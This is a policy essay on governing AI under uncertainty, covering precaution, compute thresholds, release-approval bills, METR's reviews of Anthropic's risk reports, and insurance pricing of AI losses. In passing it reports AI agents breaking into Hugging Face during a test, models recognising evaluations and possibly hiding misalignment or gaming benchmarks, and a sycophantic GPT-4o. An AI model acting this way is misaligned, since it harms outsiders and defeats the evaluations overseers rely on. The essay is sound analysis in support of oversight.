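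The precautionary principle also concerns how much evidence to require before acting. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The model supports this principle because its thresholds are far below certainty. A stricter version would ban a technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. That version ignores the losses a ban would cause, and no developer could meet it, because even a million tests without a failure cannot rule out a very low failure rate.

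### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The model needs a value for p, but Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply one for the worst AI risks. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that concrete evidence of such a threat might come too late. But they argue that governments must still set priorities, as they do when they give little attention to the risk of an alien invasion.

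One reply is that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that it is small enough to ignore. A government that does nothing is acting as if p were below the threshold, even if it never names a number. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 5% can look far more solid than the guesswork behind it. In the model, changing 5% to 10% can reverse the decision, and no existing method can distinguish between the two for an unprecedented event.

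Their own proposal, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), depends less on the number. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, and to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Some of the essay's measures protect democratic institutions, and some build the skills needed for defence. Others help however AI develops, such as better security for ordinary software, which also stops attackers who don't use AI.

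Resilience reduces the harm, H. If H falls from 100 to 50, the threshold with f = 0.1 rises from 9% to 17%, so the government can more safely wait for evidence. But strengthening thousands of hospitals and water systems takes years, and some harms may be too severe for any defence to halve.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a strong argument against measures that are hard to reverse, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents.

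### How well the premises hold up

The claim that capabilities grow quickly is hard to dispute in 2026, but new capabilities don't always lead to harm at the same speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a capability's demonstration, use and effects on society may come at different times. Whether a new hacking ability helps attackers more than defenders, for instance, depends partly on practical barriers. The delay can be long for effects on jobs, but it was very short in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

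Harm is not the only evidence of risk, and this is the best objection to the claim that evidence comes late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that safety policy should respond mainly to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Scientists also predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. Such evidence can show what harm is possible years before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't show how often that harm will occur.

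Some of the evidence is also decades old. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) compared cases from about forty years of risk regulation and found that Collingridge's dilemma had often been less severe than it sounds. Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a known pollutant. Similarly, a stolen password does much the same damage whether a person or an AI agent stole it, so a government doesn't need new evidence about AI to require good security.

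Regulators had more trouble when the way a technology caused harm was new, or when the harm depended on how people changed their behaviour. Emotional reliance on chatbots fits both descriptions. Parson also lists AI among technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different risks. That is a good reason to apply the dilemma to one risk at a time rather than to AI as a whole.

Lawmakers can make an early rule easier to undo. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating policies as provisional and planning from the start for revision and repeal. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. The European Commission's proposal to postpone some of the AI Act's rules shows that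 even a major law can be open to change.

It is also hard to say what counts as early. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent noted that the AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. Of the panel, 19% thought the EU's approach was likely to hinder innovation and 46% thought it unlikely. These are opinions from a small group, so they are weak evidence about what the law will do.

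Thresholds based on computing power are a better example of how early rules go wrong. Lawmakers treated the computing power used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power when people use them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective. Casper and colleagues defend the thresholds as perhaps the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They also note that the errors matter little if crossing the threshold means only some paperwork. A ban would make those errors much more serious.

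Regulators who acted late have often caught up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before the government made manufacturers clean them up, and Parson counts this broadly as a success. He adds that acting late works only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime. Some AI harms can also be remedied later. A shop can refund a customer whom its chatbot misled, but nobody can reverse a death or recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

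The industry may also become harder to regulate as more people depend on it. Nuclear power and aviation avoided much of this problem because regulators and operators took precautions early, even though they could not calculate the risks well. Parson thinks it helped that a few competent organisations ran the riskiest equipment and that almost everyone agreed on the need for strict control. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, which should make similar precautions possible for training and testing. The small number of developers helps much less with controlling the many ways other people use the models.

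### More than two options

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a government must either regulate before the evidence arrives or wait for it. A government can also take steps in between, such as requiring companies to produce evidence or strengthening society's defences. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

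A government can also stop an activity temporarily while experts study it. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because a few experts feared a catastrophe. They resumed under stricter laboratory rules after assessing the risks, and no catastrophe followed. Parson points out that the assessment could have been sound or everyone could have been lucky.

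These alternatives leave fewer cases in which the dilemma is real. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model next week, and early tests suggest that it might help people make biological weapons. A proper study would take three months, so the government can't have both the evidence and a release on time. But a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the developer can still publish the weights three months late but can never take them back. Unless the delay would do great harm, the case for acting before the study is done is strong even if the danger is fairly unlikely.

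A government can make that kind of decision only if it has the authority and the staff to do so within a week. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, observes that uncertainty strongly tempts governments to put off regulation until the technology's direction is clearer. A government that does so may lack both the authority and the staff when it needs them. Parson would give technically expert bodies more power to set, tighten and loosen controls, and some power to decide which technologies the controls cover. Rules made this way would be more corrigible, in Collingridge's sense, than a law that takes years to amend. Parson acknowledges that elected politicians would have less say over what the rules require.

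## What regulators demand before a model is released

A government needs legal authority to delay a model's release, even for a week, and a rule about who has to prove what. Suppose that, on the best evidence, the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. If the legal limit is 1%, neither the developer nor the government can prove which side of the limit the model falls on, so the model is held back if the burden of proof is on the developer and released if it is on the government. Evidence about the worst risks is usually at least this vague, so the burden of proof often matters more than the exact limit.

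California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are already in force. Three serious proposals are before the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026.

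| Rule | Evidence required | Who produces it | Who checks it | What lets the state stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The developer | Nobody has to before release; the attorney general can sue afterwards | Nothing in this law |
| EU AI Act (in force) | State-of-the-art evaluations and an assessment of systemic risks | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office | A decision by the Commission that restricting or withdrawing the model is necessary |
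| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers and the new regulator | A government finding that the model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Test results showing that the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The new regulator | Failure to meet the standards, or a judgement that the model is unacceptably dangerous |
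| MONITOR Act (bill) | Evidence good enough for approval | The developer and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers and the new regulator | The lack of an approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluations by outsiders, who need no licence | The developer and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators | Proof to a court of an imminent catastrophic risk |

### Disclosure in California

Under SB 53, a frontier model developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what level of capability would make it act, and which safeguards it would then use. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation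 if the developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

Developers can meet this standard with the evidence they have today, because the law sets no minimum for its quality. A developer could report that its tests lasted three days and that the model recognised half of them as tests, and then release the model anyway. SB 53 is therefore easy to comply with, though the report still gives outsiders something to criticise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, among governments that disagree about much else, on asking developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

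The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as half trust and half verification. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. Companies already set their own practices, but much of the system for checking them isn't in place. California has passed legislation to certify independent AI auditors, but the full registry isn't due until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. If OpenAI kept up its 2026 pace, it would release about a dozen more versions before then.

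### Required testing in Europe and in the FRONTIER Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, a developer sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release and normally brings in outside evaluators. The developer itself decides what level of risk is acceptable but must justify the decision.

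The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before a model is released, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission's evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can call for new safeguards. Where necessary, it can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

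A developer can meet the testing duty now because the standard depends on what the field can do. If nobody has a good test for a particular danger, a poor test may be the state of the art. The Commission could probably also meet its own burden in some cases. For example, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA screening. If OpenAI had released that variant unfixed, a specific, repeatable result like this would have supported a serious concern. A suspicion that a model is hiding its intentions would be much harder to substantiate.

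The FRONTIER Act has changed since its sponsors introduced it in July. The original version asked for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals.

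Independent verifiers could start most of this work immediately, since SecureBio, Apollo Research and METR already do it at the developers' invitation. Judging the results would be harder. A verifier can report that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, but without a binding standard, the regulator would have to decide case by case whether that is enough, probably under pressure from a company that has already announced a launch date.

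### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must for a new medicine. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The US government therefore already asks for somewhat more than federal law requires, but the next administration could drop these demands without asking Congress.

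The SAFE AI Act goes further in most respects. Three House members, one of them a Republican, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill would cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government standards. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

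Whether a developer could meet a government safety standard with today's evidence depends on the risk. If the standard capped the rate of a common fault, such as inventing web search results, a developer could estimate that rate by replaying old conversations. For biological misuse, evaluators can measure what a model knows and how well its safeguards withstand a given number of attacks, but they can't rule out that an attack nobody tried would succeed.

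Evidence about loss of control is much weaker. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She worries that people are planning to "verify" and "audit" claims before anyone has worked out how to state them in a checkable form.

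A regulator who demanded proof of safety would probably have to refuse every advanced model, at least for now. I think most regulators would accept expert judgement instead, because refusing every model is politically very hard to sustain, but they would then be approving models on evidence that the experts themselves consider weak.

### When the government has to prove the danger

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model unless the government showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. With the kinds of evidence now available, the government could rarely show this in time. For example, a developer might be unable to rule out that its model would help novices make biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

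The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the legal test is to meet. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's own staff saw a warning sign and let the run continue. A government lawyer with the same evidence would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was about to happen. Even the attack, in which nobody died, might not have met the test.

It is reasonable to involve a court, because an administration that can block a model on its own could use that power against a company it dislikes, and the company could lose months of sales before anyone reversed the block. But the court would not have to require proof of imminent catastrophe. It could check, for instance, whether the regulator had followed its own standards and relied on real test results, which is closer to how courts usually treat regulators.

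Critics of the draft included Nathan Calvin, who said it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

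Opinion in Congress on overriding state AI laws has shifted quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. Less than three months later, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

### Which models the rules cover

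Strict duties help only if the law covers the dangerous models. SB 53 and the AI Act both select models by the computing power used to train them. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many used considerably fewer, according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), where backslashN adds that the figure includes post-training.

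Most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above it. But the law would not require Anthropic to publish a report on each new model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. California would not require such reports from a less careful company that kept every model below the threshold, however capable its models were.

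The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below California's threshold but has used five times the EU's. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that a larger one poses no such risk.

That margin will shrink. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's threshold too.

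Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. But a higher threshold would also exclude some efficient frontier models, which are among those regulators most want to see. The forecast may be too high, because forecasters rely on public estimates of the computing power behind models, and Kaplan says those estimates have typically been too high for Claude models. If so, regulators also can't tell from outside which models the law covers, and need developers' own figures and a way to audit them.

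Computing power still has the big advantage that developers know roughly how much they will use before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter for selecting models for evaluations and risk assessments, and recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Kaplan's disclosure is a strong objection to using computing power as the only filter, but a weaker one to using it alongside other filters.

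Lawmakers have also tried using revenue or spending to decide which developers to regulate. An early federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That test would miss a well-funded start-up with no customers. The original FRONTIER Act instead used a company's spending on AI research and development, which is much harder to keep low while building a frontier model. Because a spending test applies to companies rather than models, it would still cover a company that learned to train models with less computing power.

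Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to go beyond certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures ability more directly than computing power does, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

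### What an outside check adds

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its most capable models. The section on misalignment presents a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons the argument might be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This is roughly the kind of document a developer would submit to a regulator under an approval system.

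Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

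For a regulator, the reason a model is considered safe matters more than the agreement that it is. Safety that results from good training is some evidence that a similar successor will be safe too, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with every release. An approval rule based on METR's best guess would probably have let Anthropic's July models through, while a rule that required confidence in their alignment would have blocked them. The first rule would become harder to satisfy as models improved, unless evidence about alignment improved too.

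The review also shows that a public report can leave readers too optimistic when a company withholds material. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found a plainer error in Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small to show much. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. With only what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed.

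Secrecy did more harm in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report had put the effect at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

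Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason, since helping others speed up AI research could increase risk. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

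A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence could avoid part of this problem by showing confidential material to a second team of evaluators and asking for an independent conclusion, without publishing anything. Under the voluntary arrangements, the company decides who sees which material.

### The comparison with medicines

People who favour approval often point to medicines. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence that the drug works and enough evidence that it is safe for its intended use. The company usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands in randomised trials. FDA reviewers see the detailed data, including trade secrets. A standard review takes about ten months, and the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves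 it.

Drug trials, like AI tests, miss rare harms because they cover far fewer cases than actual use does. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. If two million people then take it, up to 2,000 of them could have that reaction. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and can order more studies or take a drug off the market. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

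Drug approval is a good model for AI in some respects. The developer carries the burden of proof, independent experts see the real data, and monitoring continues after approval. Trials also expose people to a drug gradually. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although an AI developer isn't required to learn anything in particular from the partners it chooses.

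Drug-style approval is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models because they have no defined list of uses. A drug has a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, and a trial measures whether it does that. A drug's chemical structure also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a model's instructions, tools and filters every week. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA partly addresses this problem by letting manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future changes, which they can then make without a new application. A similar rule could let a developer adjust a chatbot's tone freely but require a new review before giving it access to bank accounts.

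Drug trials also rest on assumptions that fail for AI. A model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a pill doesn't do. One patient's bad reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely, but once one user finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. Most side effects harm the person who chose to take the drug, while AI can also harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

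Withdrawing a chatbot works at least as well as withdrawing a drug, unless people have downloaded the model's weights. An approval system could therefore set a stricter standard for publishing a model's weights than for offering the same model through a website.

### Cost, delay and false assurance

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testing could be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

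The job looks manageable on a rough calculation. If five developers each released a model every two months, as OpenAI did in 2026, the agency would have 30 models a year to review. If one team could review a model in three weeks, two teams would be enough. If each review took three months, the agency would need eight teams. With only five, it could finish 20 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow by ten models a year. Salaries for eight teams are a small expense for a government, but few people have the skills, and AI companies can pay them far more.

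Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, who argues that a competitive market of independent private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. But verifiers who compete for developers' business may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did with mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Freedman proposes holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. That would work well for common faults, but a verifier could approve unsafe models for years before a rare catastrophe revealed the mistake.

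Critics also say that reviews would take too long for a technology that changes every two months. They are partly mistaken, because an agency can review several models at once. With a three-month review, OpenAI could still release a model every two months, but each one would reach the public three months later. People would go without the new model's improvements for those three months, which could be a serious loss if it was much better at finding security flaws or diagnosing disease. An agency could reduce that loss by letting selected hospitals or security teams use the model during the review.

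The wait before the system starts may matter more than the time each review takes. Hashim and colleagues call timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At its current pace, OpenAI would make nine releases in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but for those 18 months would have to use them without most of the evidence the rest of the bill is meant to produce.

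A harder objection is that approval can create false assurance. Suppose two models in every 100 are dangerous, and a review catches half of those without rejecting any safe ones. Of the 99 models that pass, one is still dangerous, so the review cuts the risk that a released model is dangerous from 2% to about 1%. But if companies trust approved models so much that they give them twice as much access to their systems, that benefit disappears.

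Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, whose checks on Anthropic are voluntary, isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

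METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, since a captured reviewer probably wouldn't call the company's case "far from adequate". In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access like that of its own risk teams. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It removed nothing, but the public can't know whether a company has ever blocked a more critical one. Bank supervisors don't need a bank's permission to report what they find, and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act wouldn't need a company's invitation either.

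## How insurers treat a risk with little loss history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few claims that they know involved AI. An insurer that sells yearly policies to businesses still has to decide how to treat losses caused by AI at every renewal, while a regulator can put off its decisions about AI. The insurer can charge for these losses, exclude them, or leave the old wording unchanged and find out later whether it covers them.

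### How a premium is built

An insurer first estimates the expected loss, which is how often a policyholder will make a claim multiplied by what an average claim costs. It then adds a margin in case the estimate is too low, and enough to cover its costs and profit. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI agents. It expects 1% of them to make a claim each year, at an average of $200,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 per policy. If it adds $400 for uncertainty, and costs and profit take 40% of the premium, it has to charge

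($2,000 + $400) / (1 − 0.4) = $4,000

If the true claim rate is 3%, claims will cost $6,000 per policy and the insurer will lose money. It could assume 3% from the start, but that risks adverse selection, in which careful businesses find the price too high and leave while reckless ones stay.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a similar formula for AI agents. They multiply the cost of a failure by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use, then adjust for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance of many claims at once. Measuring use makes sense, because a company that moves an agent from a pilot to all its customers can multiply its risk without growing at all. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can cover AI.)

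### How many claims are enough

Actuaries have a classical standard for trusting a claim rate, which is a 90% chance that the estimate is within 5% of the truth. If claims are independent and an insurer expects n of them, the actual number typically varies by about √n. To include 90% of outcomes, the range has to extend 1.645 times that far in each direction, so

1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

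An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims can give its own data some weight. A common rule sets that weight at √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims. The insurer takes the rest of its estimate from a similar kind of insurance or from expert judgement.

| Claims | Margin of error (90% confidence) | Weight on the insurer's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 10% |
| 100 | 16% | 30% |
| 400 | 8% | 61% |
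| 1,082 | 5% | 100% |

At 100 claims a year, the insurer in the example would need almost eleven years to reach 1,082. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 65 models in that time. If the insurer counted only claims from the latest two months, it would have about 17, with a margin of error of 40%.

The standard also applies only to how often claims occur. An insurer needs more claims to estimate their total cost equally well if some cost far more than others. If the standard deviation of claim costs is three times the average, the insurer needs ten times as many claims, or about 10,800.

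Past claims can be a poor guide to both the frequency and the cost of future ones. Trout and colleagues built rough indexes of AI incidents and AI use from public data. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents about doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the two years. An insurer that priced a 2025 policy from the 2023 rate would have overestimated the frequency about fivefold. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, so the same insurer might have underestimated the cost. Trout and colleagues consider their data too noisy for strong conclusions.

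Insurers with good judgement can do business with far fewer than 1,082 claims. According to Trout and colleagues, by the 1970s nuclear insurers with very little data had estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants. AI insurers could hire engineers too, but their inspections would go out of date sooner than those of a reactor, which stays much the same for decades.

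### What the first claims and lawsuits show

AI ranks second among the risks businesses name in Allianz's yearly survey, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz thinks labelling explains much of the difference. Many AI losses are filed under cyberattacks, product liability or claims against company directors, and most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI's role. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so a business may not know that AI contributed to its loss. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can say how many AI claims are mislabelled until insurers start recording AI's role in losses.

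Researchers have instead tried to build a loss history from public sources. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that looked at where AI harm is appearing first. Deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) and copyright disputes lead, while businesses that use AI rather than build it barely appear.

That gap is a problem for insurers because those businesses are most of their potential customers. The businesses may have had few losses, settled quietly, or had losses too recent to have reached a court. A count of incidents and lawsuits doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if all 962 cases were separate insurance claims of a single kind, they would fall just short of 1,082.

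Counts of lawsuits also depend heavily on what researchers include. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI lawsuits by American consumers in 2025 alone, more than three times the study's total. American lawsuits over generative AI started from a very small base, but a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that they grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

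Incident databases are a poor substitute for claims data, because an insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim that the policy covers. If a chatbot missed a man's melanoma and he never connected the harm to the chatbot, he would not make a claim and the insurer would pay nothing. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal court opinions, found that the harms people record as AI incidents differ from those that courts deal with.

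### When one model fails for everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year, it can expect 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In 95% of years it will have between about 80 and 120 claims. If each claim costs $200,000, 120 claims cost $24 million, which the insurer can pay from a premium income of $40 million.

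Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes a loss for every one of them. Each business still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the average is still 100 claims a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year there are 10,000, which cost $2 billion, or 50 years of premiums.

Selling more policies doesn't make an insurer's yearly losses more predictable if every policy depends on the same AI model. Doubling the number of policies then doubles the loss when that model fails. If losses were independent, doubling the number would reduce the typical variation in the yearly total, for example from 10% to 7% of the average.

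The insurer could instead hold enough capital to survive the bad year. Capital rules typically require insurers to be able to withstand a loss expected only once in 200 years, and this disaster is more likely than that. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $2 billion at risk, the capital costs $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy, which is five times the expected loss.

Real policyholders don't all depend on one model, but Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. If the insurer's customers were spread evenly across three providers with independent faults, a bad year would bring about 3,300 claims instead of 10,000, but bad years would come about three times as often. Many companies that build on these models also keep a second provider in reserve, which helps when a model goes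 offline but not when it gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

Claims data may not reveal the shared risk until it has caused a ruinous loss. Suppose each business has a 0.9% chance each year of a separate loss, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a shared fault that hits every business. The average is again 100 claims a year. After ten years the insurer will probably have about 900 claims, nearly enough for the classical standard, and there is a 99% chance that the shared fault won't have occurred. If it hasn't, the insurer's estimate of the average will be only about 10% too low, but its data won't include the event that could bankrupt it. Capital rules based on a one-in-200-year loss wouldn't require the insurer to prepare for that event, which is expected only once in 1,000 years.

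No shared AI fault had caused a catastrophic insured loss when Trout and colleagues published their report in July 2026. They cite the sycophantic version of GPT-4o as an example of how one company's change can reach every user at once. Claims can also rise together without any fault in a model, for instance if one court ruling makes all businesses liable for what their chatbots say.

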